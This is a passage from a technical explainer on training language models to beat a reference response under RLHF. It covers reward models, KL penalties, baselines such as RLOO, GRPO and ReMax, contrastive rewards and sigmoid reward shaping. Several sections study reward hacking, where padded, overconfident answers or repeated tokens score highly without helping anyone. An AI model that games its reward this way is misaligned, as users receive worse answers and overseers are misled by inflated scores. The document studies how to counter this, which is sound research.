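# Training a language model to improve on a reference response

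## Rewards, reference responses and the three places a reference can enter

Training a language model to improve on a reference response means rewarding it for writing a better answer than the reference, which is another answer to the same prompt. The reference may come from a person, an older model or the same model a moment earlier. This approach is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, the model writes an answer, a scoring model scores it based only on the prompt and the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the reference-relative variants, the score usually depends on the reference too.

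The model receives a prompt x and writes a response y. The model being trained is called the policy, π. It assigns each possible response a probability π(y|x) and answers by sampling one response according to these probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action that earns one reward, as the RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains.

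### From preferences to a score

RLHF gets its rewards from comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a replacement for asking for an absolute score. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt x and a response y.

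The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers y to y':

P(y beats y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible.

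The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine which score should count as zero. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's team chose the zero point by shifting the scores for all prompts by the same amount, so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Labelers never compare responses to different prompts, so the data don't determine whether a 4 on one prompt is as good as a 4 on another. r(x,y) is usually called an absolute reward, in the sense that computing it requires no second response, but a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

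The formula also assumes that all of a judge's preferences fit on one scale. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people sometimes have such preferences, typically because a different quality decides each comparison.

A small example will serve from here on. One prompt has three possible responses:

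- a plain answer, with a reward-model score of 2 and a true quality of 2;
- a better answer, with a score of 3 and a true quality of 3;
- a padded answer, long and confident but thin, with a score of 9 and a true quality of 1.

True quality is on the same scale as the score, but nobody running the training can see it. The plain answer is the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores give the padded answer a probability of 0.999 of beating the plain one, while the true qualities give a probability of 0.27.

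### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. The RLHF Book gives examples close to the padded answer: verbose, confident responses that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model's training made them score highly. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of preferences from labelers whose choices weren't used in training, not far below the 72.6% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another. Such average accuracy offers little protection against reward hacking, because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, and those include a disproportionate share of responses that the reward model overrates.

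Bai and colleagues showed this effect in a 2022 experiment described in the RLHF Book. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

The standard defence is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. With that charge included, the absolute objective is to maximise

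average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Here π₀ is a frozen earlier copy of the model (many papers write π_ref) and β sets the price. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows large when the policy often writes things that the frozen copy would almost never write. The RLHF Book finds this penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, though many projects that train models on reasoning problems switch it off.

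Raheja and Pochhi give the exact solution to this objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r(x,y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the frozen model gives the three example answers equal probability and β = 1, the best policy writes the padded answer 99.7% of the time. This raises the average score from 4.7 to 9.0 but lowers average true quality from 2 to 1. Raising β to 10 cuts the padded answer's share to 49%, but average quality is 1.8, still below the original 2. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the frozen model, regardless of whether the move improves or reduces true quality.

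### How the score changes the model

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so the exact solution cannot be computed and training relies on sampling. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the basic step, the policy gradient, from the goal of maximising expected reward. The policy writes a response, and the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The reward multiplies this change. In the example all three scores are positive, so sampling any answer pushes its probability up, and the plain answer becomes less likely only because the other two get bigger pushes when they are sampled. The updates are correct on average but noisy over a few samples. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that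 prompt, from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, makes the response more likely if positive and less likely if negative. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce its variance.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns alongside the policy and predicts, at each token, how much reward the rest of the response will bring. PPO also limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The critic requires a lot of memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is also hard to train well, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response while the critic must make a prediction at every token. Shen and colleagues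 note that when the advantage calculation uses the critic's predictions for later tokens, errors in those predictions can bias the update.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper's experiments, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *OR Else* (2026) observes that how informative the advantage is depends on the group's size and on how much its rewards differ. If every response earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. A response's advantage also depends heavily on which other responses are in the group. If the policy writes each of the example's three answers once, the mean score is 4.67 and the advantages are −0.86 for the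 plain answer, −0.54 for the better answer and +1.40 for the padded one. The update then makes the better answer less likely, although it beats the plain answer on both score and quality. Without the padded answer in the group, the better answer's advantage would have been +1.

GRPO already scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. But the baseline is the group's average reward, which changes with each new set of samples, rather than the reward of a particular response that the model has to beat.

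### Three things called "reference"

The literature uses the word "reference" for three different objects, and a single training run can contain all of them.

The reference policy is the frozen model π₀ in the KL penalty. It is a probability distribution over all responses, and it affects training only through that penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving away from it. *DeepSeekMath* calls it the reference model and says it is usually the initial model from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. In an iterative version of GRPO, the same paper resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round.

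A reference response, written y_ref, is one particular text. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for emotionally responsive dialogue, uses winning answers from a preference dataset as its reference responses. One can also sample a reference response from the reference policy, which makes the two easy to confuse. The KL penalty depends on how probable the new response is under the reference policy, whereas a comparison with y_ref tests whether the new response is better than one response sampled from that policy.

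A ground-truth answer is a known correct solution, such as the number at the end of a mathematics problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if a checker finds its answer equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise, and adds a KL penalty to a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also checks responses against known answers but omits the KL term. A response can at best match a ground-truth answer, so neither set-up contains a reference response in the sense used here. A reference response is one the model is trained to improve on, and it may be mediocre or even wrong.

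### Where a reference response can enter

Researchers have long tested models by comparing them with a fixed baseline. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on an absolute reward, but mainly judged its models by how often labelers preferred their responses to those of a baseline model, which it chose because its performance was near the middle of the models being compared. Reference-relative training makes this kind of comparison part of training, where it can enter in three places. The KL penalty stays the same in each of the objectives below.

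**Subtraction.** The training program scores both responses with the same reward model and rewards the difference:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

**Comparison.** The reward is the estimated chance that the new response wins:

maximise the average of P(y beats y_ref)

The reward can be the probability that the policy's response y beats the reference y_ref on prompt x. With a Bradley-Terry reward model r, this probability is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)), so the reward is between 0 and 1. *Echo-N1* rewards its policy with a win probability of this kind. The probability can also come from a pairwise judge, a model that reads the two responses together and doesn't have to score them separately.

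**Input.** The policy reads the reference response before it writes:

maximise the average of r(x,y), with y drawn from π(y|x, y_ref)

A model used this way is called an improver. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023), one model writes a first response and an improver rewrites it. The improver can then rewrite its own output. An improver's reward may be absolute, as in the formula above, or it may be a difference or a win probability, so a reference can enter in more than one place at once.

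For the running example, subtraction and comparison give these rewards:

| Response | True quality | Reward-model score | Score minus the reference's | Win probability against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (the reference) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Better | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Padded | 1 | 9 | 7 | 0.999 |

Subtracting the reference's reward changes only the learning signal, as long as the choice of reference does not depend on the response being scored. Every answer to the prompt loses the same two points, so the ranking and the best policy under the KL penalty stay the same. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, that policy still produces the padded answer 99.7% of the time.

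A win probability computed from reward-model scores also keeps the ranking, because σ rises whenever its input does, so the padded answer remains on top. But its lead over the better answer shrinks from six points to 0.27. Since the KL penalty trades reward against distance from π₀, the best policy will generally divide its probability differently, even though the order is the same. A pairwise judge can also change which answer is best. It need not rank answers as the reward model does, and might pick the plain answer when comparing it with the padded one.

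Putting the reference in the input changes the task. If the reward is still r(x,y), the padded answer still has the highest score of the three, whatever draft is in the input. But the policy now has a separate distribution over responses for each pair of prompt and draft, and so does π₀, the frozen model that the KL penalty compares it with. A rewrite that π₀ would hardly ever produce from the prompt alone may be quite likely when the input includes a similar draft, so producing it adds little to the penalty. The best policy can therefore differ between two drafts for the same prompt.

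## Subtracting the reference's score from the reward

The policy learns from r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref), the gap between its own score and the reference's. The reference's score acts as a baseline, and researchers have studied baselines since the early 1990s. Their theory shows that subtracting a baseline can make training less noisy but can't change which answers the objective favours.

### The average update and its variance

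Let b be the baseline. It may depend on the prompt x but not on the sampled response y. One sample changes the parameters in proportion to (r(x,y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x). Averaged over the policy's responses, the term containing b is

Σ π(y|x) · b · ∇ log π(y|x) = b · Σ ∇π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all responses y. The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The last uses the fact that the probabilities always sum to one, whatever the parameters are. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give this proof and add that b may depend on the model's own parameters. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the argument token by token, in which case b may also depend on the text written so far. A randomly drawn reference is fine too, provided the draw is independent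 of y. The proof fails if the program looks at y first and then picks, say, the stored answer most similar to it.

So the average update is the same with any such baseline. But training averages over a limited number of samples, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a score of 10 and B with a score of 11. The policy has one parameter, θ, and writes B with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and ∇ log π is +0.5 when the policy writes B and −0.5 when it writes A.

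| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 10 (A is the reference) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25 | 7.5 | −7 | 0.25 | 52.56 |

Without a baseline, half of the updates make the worse answer more likely, and every update is at least twenty times as large as the average update. It then takes 441 samples to bring the standard error of the mean update down to the size of the mean, compared with one sample when A is the reference. A badly chosen baseline, as in the last row, can be worse than none.

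The general rule is that the variance equals its lowest achievable value plus

(b − b*)² × (average of ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²)

where b* is the best baseline. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, derive b* as an average of the rewards in which each response's weight is the squared size of its gradient. A reference response therefore reduces the variance when its score is closer to b* than zero is. If the reward model's scores for a prompt all lie far from zero, almost any answer to that prompt will do.

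The best baseline, b*, is not always the expected reward. If the policy in the example writes B 90% of the time, the expected reward is 10.9 but b* is 10.1. The rare answer A moves θ nine times as far as B when it appears, so its reward counts for more in b*.

### From REINFORCE to group averages

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward, comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) also credits Williams with a baseline that takes very little compute, the moving average of all rewards so far. This average doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is a poor baseline for prompts whose scores are unusually high or low.

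Rennie and colleagues used the model's own output to set a separate baseline for each input, and so called their method self-critical training. Their model wrote captions for images, and the reward was CIDEr, an automatic measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones. For each image, the program sampled one caption and also produced the greedy caption by choosing the most probable word at every step. It then subtracted the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's score. Training made samples that scored higher than the greedy caption more likely and the rest less likely. The greedy caption is already a reference response, a particular text that the model has to beat, although it changes as the model learns.

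In a comparison over four random seeds, captions scored 110.4 on average after training with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy one, so most of the benefit came from having any baseline. The greedy baseline generally gave lower gradient variance than the learned one, but much higher variance in the first pass through the data. Rennie and colleagues explain that most sampled captions at that stage scored well below the greedy caption. This means b was far above b*. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later replaced the greedy baseline with one that Mnih and Rezende had proposed in 2016 and got better captions without extra computation.

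*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the greedy baseline to RLHF. The policy generates one sampled response and one greedy response, and the update uses the difference between their reward-model scores. This requires a second response for every prompt but no critic. On four GPUs, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 45,000 samples took 2.8 hours with ReMax and 6.0 hours with PPO when both used the same memory-saving technique. Both methods reached an average reward of 5.13. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's on 63.6% of AlpacaEval's 805 test instructions. On the preference dataset used for training, ReMax's answers were also longer than PPO's, at 178 tokens against 132, which may explain part of that preference. *SPPO* (2026) still uses ReMax as a point of comparison, on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

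Li and colleagues proved that their baseline lowers the variance for a one-token response with two possible tokens, as long as the better token has a probability of at most 0.5. They conjectured that the result holds more generally. Above that limit, the baseline can raise the variance. If the rewards in the two-answer example are changed to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is correct 90% of the time, the variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0729 with the greedy answer's reward as the baseline, 81 times as much. Using the expected reward, 0.9, as the baseline also raises the variance, to 0.0576. With scores of 10 and 11 and the same probabilities, the greedy baseline instead cuts the variance from 9.18 to 0.0729. Subtraction helps mainly when scores are far from zero, which can easily happen with a reward model but not with a checker that gives only ones and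 zeros.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested a different source for the baseline, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. The policy writes k responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other k − 1. Since the responses are independent draws, the proof above applies. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the original ones 77.9% of the time with k = 4 and 74.2% with k = 2, compared with 70.7% for REINFORCE with a moving average and 67.6% for PPO. RLOO also trains on k responses per prompt where REINFORCE trains on one, so its lead over REINFORCE can't be attributed to the baseline alone. On a dialogue task with a Llama model, RLOO's lead over PPO was much larger, 64.1% against 32.0%, but the PPO run probably went wrong, since its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens against RLOO's 60.6.

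In the same paper, Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance is a smaller problem for language models than for other reinforcement learners, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In PPO, λ controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions instead of the reward received. Lower values reduce variance but introduce bias. Training reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, and they conclude that reducing variance isn't worth any bias here. They still subtracted a learned baseline at λ = 1, their best setting, so the result isn't evidence against baselines, which reduce variance without adding bias.

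GRPO's group mean differs from RLOO's baseline only in that it includes the response's own reward. For a group of G responses, subtracting the group mean from a response's reward gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the others. With 64 responses, the difference is under 2%. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts in the update.

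### When the reference's score cancels

Suppose someone adds a reference response to GRPO or RLOO by subtracting its score from every reward. In a group of responses to one prompt, each reward falls by the same amount c. The average of the others also falls by c, so RLOO's advantage is

(r(x,y) − c) − (mean of the others − c) = r(x,y) − mean of the others

In GRPO, subtracting c from every reward also lowers the group mean by c and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages stay the same. In the earlier group with scores of 2, 3 and 9, subtracting the plain answer's score of 2 gives rewards of 0, 1 and 7, and the advantages are still −0.86, −0.54 and +1.40. The reference response therefore has no effect on training. The subtraction also cancels in ReMax, because the greedy response's reward falls by c too.

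The reference's score cancels only when the whole group shares it. If the program draws a new reference for each response, the scores no longer cancel, but they only add noise.

PPO's baseline comes from a critic instead of a group. Subtracting the reference's score from each reward lowers the expected reward by the same amount, and once the critic has learned the new expectation, its baseline falls equally, so the two changes again cancel. Before that, though, subtraction can make the critic's task easier. The critic would otherwise have to learn how high scores tend to be for each prompt. If the references are typical outputs of the starting model, subtraction makes the expected reward close to zero for every prompt at the start of training, and the critic only has to track the policy's progress from there. Subtraction can therefore help PPO to the extent that the critic is inaccurate.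 It can also help REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, which doesn't estimate the expected reward for individual prompts.

### The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores

Reward-model scores need a correction like this because the labelers' comparisons don't fix a zero point for any prompt. The scores for a prompt can therefore all include an arbitrary offset c(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Its value depends on the network's starting point and how the network generalises.

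The single shift that OpenAI applied to all of InstructGPT's scores fixes the average offset but leaves the differences between prompts. Subtracting a reference's score for the same prompt removes c(x) completely:

(r(x,y) + c(x)) − (r(x,y_ref) + c(x)) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers. The first prompt's answers score 10 and 11, and the second's score 0 and 1, so the prompts' scores differ only by an offset of ten points. A moving average over both prompts settles at 5.5, five points from the best baseline for either one, and the gradient estimate has a variance of 6.25 on each. Using the lower-scoring answer to each prompt as its reference reduces the variance to 0.0625, a hundredth of that. RLOO, GRPO and a good critic handle the offset just as well.

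Subtracting the reference's score makes the reward depend on the reference's quality and on any error the reward model makes in scoring it. If the reference for a prompt is excellent, most responses to that prompt get negative rewards. This does no harm on average, as the proof shows, but it moves b away from b*.

### Contrastive rewards

The best-known attempt to use such a score in RLHF dates from when PPO was the usual algorithm. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled k responses to each training prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning began. They scored these responses with the reward model and subtracted the average score from every reward the policy received on that prompt. Because the references never change, they had to compute each prompt's average only once.

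In theory more samples should help, because the expected squared error of a baseline that averages k random scores falls in proportion to 1/k. In the example with scores of 10 and 11, the baseline adds an average of 0.0625 to the variance with one reference, 0.021 with three and 0.0125 with five.

The team trained Llama 7B models on dialogue, summarisation and safety data and compared them with models trained by ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed with the order. In the paper's "human evaluation", three people decided only the pairs that GPT-4 had left tied or inconsistent. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against PPO.

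| Task | GPT-4 alone | With human help, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 11.0 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 9.8 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Summaries | 27.0 | 3.0, sign unclear | 15.0, sign unclear | 28.0 |
| Safety data | 7.1 | – | – | 6.1 |

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. For summaries, the paper reports gains of 3 and 15 points with one and three references, but the percentages printed beside them show losses of that size, unless wins and losses were swapped. For helpful dialogue with five references, the main results give a lead of 23 points, but the comparison of different values of k gives 18.5. The dialogue and summary comparisons used 100 prompts each, so each margin has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points. The contrastive models probably did beat PPO on summaries and harmless dialogue, but the evidence that five references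 are better than one is weak.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues also used two outside reward models as judges, and these gave different estimates of the effect's size. On the dialogue data, the contrastive model's win rate against the PPO model was 54.4% with UltraRM as the judge and 77.2% with PairRM, although both judges were trained on the same preference dataset. Using five references instead of one raised the UltraRM win rate from 49.2% to 54.4% on dialogue, from 74% to 80% on summaries, and from 51.4% to 51.8% on the safety data. In a separate test with Mistral 7B models, scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation, were nearly equal, at 6.90 for contrastive rewards and 6.88 for PPO. The difference was larger under adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive model and 11.6% against the PPO model.

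The paper also finds that contrastive rewards help most on prompts where the starting model's answers scored low, which it interprets as hard prompts. This assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, but a low score can equally mean that the reward model gave the prompt a low offset.

#### The rescaling factor

How much of the improvement came from subtraction itself is hard to tell, because the team changed something else as well. They had first removed a standard step that divides rewards by their running standard deviation, because it slowed learning. Without it, they write, subtracting from the reward "is comparable to reducing the learning rate". They therefore multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor (the paper calls it λ, but it has nothing to do with PPO's λ):

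running mean of the original reward ÷ running mean of the contrastive reward

Subtracting the reference's score makes individual updates smaller, as a lower learning rate would, but a lower learning rate also shrinks the average update, while subtraction doesn't change it. In the example with answer A as the reference, the original reward averages 10.5 and the contrastive reward 0.5, so the factor is 21. Multiplying by this factor raises the average update from 0.25 to 5.25 and the variance from 0.0625 to 27.56. The variance is then the same as with no baseline, but the average update is 21 times as large.

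If the factor multiplies the reward by 4 but not the KL penalty, the policy trains as if the penalty were a quarter of its nominal size. The PPO baseline had no such multiplier, so some of the reported gains could come from the policy being freer to move away from its starting point. The published comparisons cannot separate this effect from that of subtraction.

At the start of training, the policy is the same model that wrote the references, so the average contrastive reward is close to zero. The factor divides by this average, so it can be very large. It can also be negative, which would reverse the ranking of the answers, and the formula doesn't prevent this. The factor also depends on the average original score, which includes the arbitrary offsets that the subtraction removed.

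#### The theorem

The paper supports its method with a theorem for the case in which every reward is 0 or 1. Let r* be the true reward of the policy's response. The reward model makes two kinds of error: it gives a bad response a 1 with probability c₀ and a good response a 0 with probability c₁. The theorem, which treats the average over k references as a single draw r_base, states that

average of (r − r_base) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(r ≠ r_base) × (2P(r* = 1) − 1)

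if r and r_base are independent once r* is known. From the right-hand side the paper infers that contrastive rewards penalise the reward model's uncertainty, make training more robust to its errors, and give less weight to hard prompts.

The theorem is false as stated, because it fails at the start of training. The policy and the model that wrote the references are then identical, so r and r_base have the same average and the left-hand side is zero. If 80% of responses are good and both error rates are 10%, the reward model gives a 1 to 74% of responses. Two independent responses, which meet the theorem's condition, then get different rewards 38.5% of the time, so the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.385 × 0.6, or about 0.18.

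The proof makes two mistakes. First, for cases where r and r_base agree, it uses the reward model's ordinary accuracy on good responses, which is 90% in this example. The correct figure is 96%, because most references have a reward of 1, so a good response whose reward agrees with an independent reference's is more likely than usual to have a reward of 1. Second, the proof assumes that r and r_base agree equally often whether the policy's response is good or bad, but in the example they agree 69% of the time for good responses and 31% for bad ones.

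If the reward model's error rates are the same for both sets of responses, a correct version takes one line:

average of (r − r_base) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × (share of good responses from the policy − share of good references)

This is zero when the two models are the same. The factor (1 − c₀ − c₁) shrinks the learning signal on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, with or without subtraction, since the average absolute reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(r* = 1). Subtraction removes only the constant c₀, so the theorem doesn't support the claimed robustness to reward-model errors. The paper's separate claim that subtraction reduces variance rests on the standard theory of baselines and is sound within its limited scope.

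### Baselines that follow the policy

A score computed before training also goes out of date. As the policy improves, its responses diverge from the fixed references, and b* usually changes with them. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly looks for baselines that stay current.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt. Each new result updates the estimate, and older results count for less the more the policy has changed since the prompt was last used. The baseline is the estimate from before the current response, so the proof of unbiasedness still applies. The method needs only one response per prompt, and it still gets a training signal from prompts where a GRPO group's responses would have been all right or all wrong. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, average accuracy on five sets of hard mathematics problems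 was 3.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The method also chooses prompts according to how uncertain their outcome is and normalises advantages over the whole batch, so the baseline is only one of several changes that could explain the gain.

Xu and Ding contrast their tracker with A*-PO, a method by Brantley and colleagues that is closer to contrastive rewards. Like contrastive rewards, A*-PO computes a number for each prompt before training, but it estimates what the best possible policy would earn instead of using what the starting model earned. Xu and Ding say this estimate doesn't adapt as the policy changes.

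Hao and colleagues aim for b* directly. Computing it exactly requires the size of each response's gradient, which takes a lot of computation, so they assume that squared gradient size grows in proportion to a response's length. Their baseline is then the average reward weighted by length. If a correct answer has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one 3,000, the baseline is 0.25, where GRPO's would be 0.5. Their method scored about the same as GRPO on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 68.5% against 68.0% in 2024 and 50.0% against 50.2% in 2025. The chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts at the 2025 problems was higher, at 85.3% against GRPO's 81.3%. Hao and colleagues attribute the differences to the baseline, but their method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

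*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same gradient-weighted average for whole responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) extends it to training on responses generated by an older version of the policy, which is common when many machines generate text in parallel. This training corrects for how much more or less likely the current policy is to generate each response, and the best baseline must also account for that correction. All of these methods use an estimate of how well the policy does on the prompt, and none needs a particular response to beat. A reference response's score can reduce variance only by serving as such an estimate.

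### The variance that learning needs

This literature also uses "variance" for the spread of rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to write to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this reward variance from the variance of gradient estimates. Training suffers when reward variance is too low. If all the likely responses earn nearly the same reward, there is little to gain from choosing among them, and the gradient almost vanishes. In the two-answer example, moving B's score from 11 to 10.01 cuts the average update from 0.25 to 0.0025.

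Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. If the variance is eight times smaller, the lower bound on this time doubles. This holds even if the reward model ranks responses perfectly, because the gaps between their scores can still be tiny.

Their experiments support this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO against several reward models, and measured the true reward with a separate, high-quality reward model that stood in for human preferences. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It improved the true reward more slowly than models that ranked about two-thirds of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances of around 0.6. Across all the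 reward models used for training, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83. For accuracy the correlation was −0.40, partly because the accurate, low-variance model had been deliberately included. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and in some cases could fall.

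Subtracting a fixed reference score does not change the reward variance, because it shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount. In the example, the reward variance is 0.25 with any of the baselines in the table, while the variance of the updates ranges from 0 to 52.56. Drawing a new reference from the policy for each response raises the variance of the relative rewards to 0.5, but the increase comes from the references and contains no information about which answer is better. If a reward model gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores, the policy will learn slowly whichever reference score is subtracted.

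## Turning the score difference into a bounded reward

Subtracting the reference's score leaves the best policy unchanged because every answer to a prompt loses the same amount. Passing the difference through a curve that flattens does change the best policy, because an extra point of score then adds more reward near the reference than far above it. The reference's score sets the position of the curve, so it now affects how strongly the policy prefers one answer to another.

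### The sigmoid of the difference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward is σ(z), where z = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) is the score difference. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats the reference. The references are responses sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model that the policy starts from. If a prompt has several references, PAR computes σ(z) for each and averages them.

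The method follows two design principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The team wanted a bound because, in their PPO runs, the policy's judged quality began to fall once its reward-model scores passed a certain level. Very large rewards also made the critic's predictions harder to learn. The reward rises quickly at first because the policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the references, so z starts near zero, where σ is steepest. Raising z from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds 0.0016. The team revised the principles in 2026. An earlier version of the paper listed a third, that the reward should depend on the difference from a reference and not on the raw score.

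The win probability that gives the method its name is the reward model's estimate, computed from the same two scores that subtraction uses. It adds no new evidence about which answer is better, unlike the verdict of a judge that reads both. It also depends on which response the answer is compared against, as any win rate does.

### How much the curve protects

In the running example, PAR cuts the padded answer's lead over the better one from 6 to 0.27, but the padded answer still ranks first.

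Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 1, subtraction multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the better one by e^6, or 403, while PAR multiplies them by e^0.27, or 1.3. If the three answers start out equally likely, the best policy writes the padded answer 99.7% of the time under subtraction and 42% under PAR. Average true quality is 1.01 under subtraction and 1.90 under PAR, both below the starting model's 2.00.

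Most of this improvement comes from the smaller size of the rewards, and a heavier KL penalty would have a similar effect. Subtraction with β = 15.7 ends at the same KL divergence from the starting policy as PAR with β = 1, and gives an average quality of 1.86. The shape of the curve accounts for the remaining 0.04.

The protection also disappears if β shrinks. With β = 0.1, PAR multiplies the padded answer's odds against the better one by 14.6, the padded answer's share rises to 93%, and average quality drops to 1.13. In general, two answers that both beat the reference differ by less than 0.5 in reward, so their odds can change by a factor of at most e^(0.5/β), which is 1.6 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.1. Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005, at which the best policy for the example would favour the padded answer over the better one by a factor of about 10^23. So the theory of the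 best policy can't explain why PAR works in practice. More plausibly, training stops long before reaching this optimum, and the flat part of the curve slows the policy's progress towards it.

The curve's steepness also matters. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) places a sigmoid with adjustable sharpness around a threshold for each prompt. At zero sharpness, the reward has no effect on the policy. As the sharpness grows, the curve approaches a hard threshold. A hard threshold is optimal in the paper's analysis, but it gives many different responses the same reward, and a tiny change in score can flip the reward. In the running example, replacing σ(z) with σ(3z) cuts the factor at β = 0.1 from 14.6 to 1.6, because the better answer is then close to the top of the curve.

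### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier arrived at a similar reward, log σ(z), by asking what alignment should aim for. They call a response good if it would beat the reference, and they want the policy to write what the starting model would write if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to

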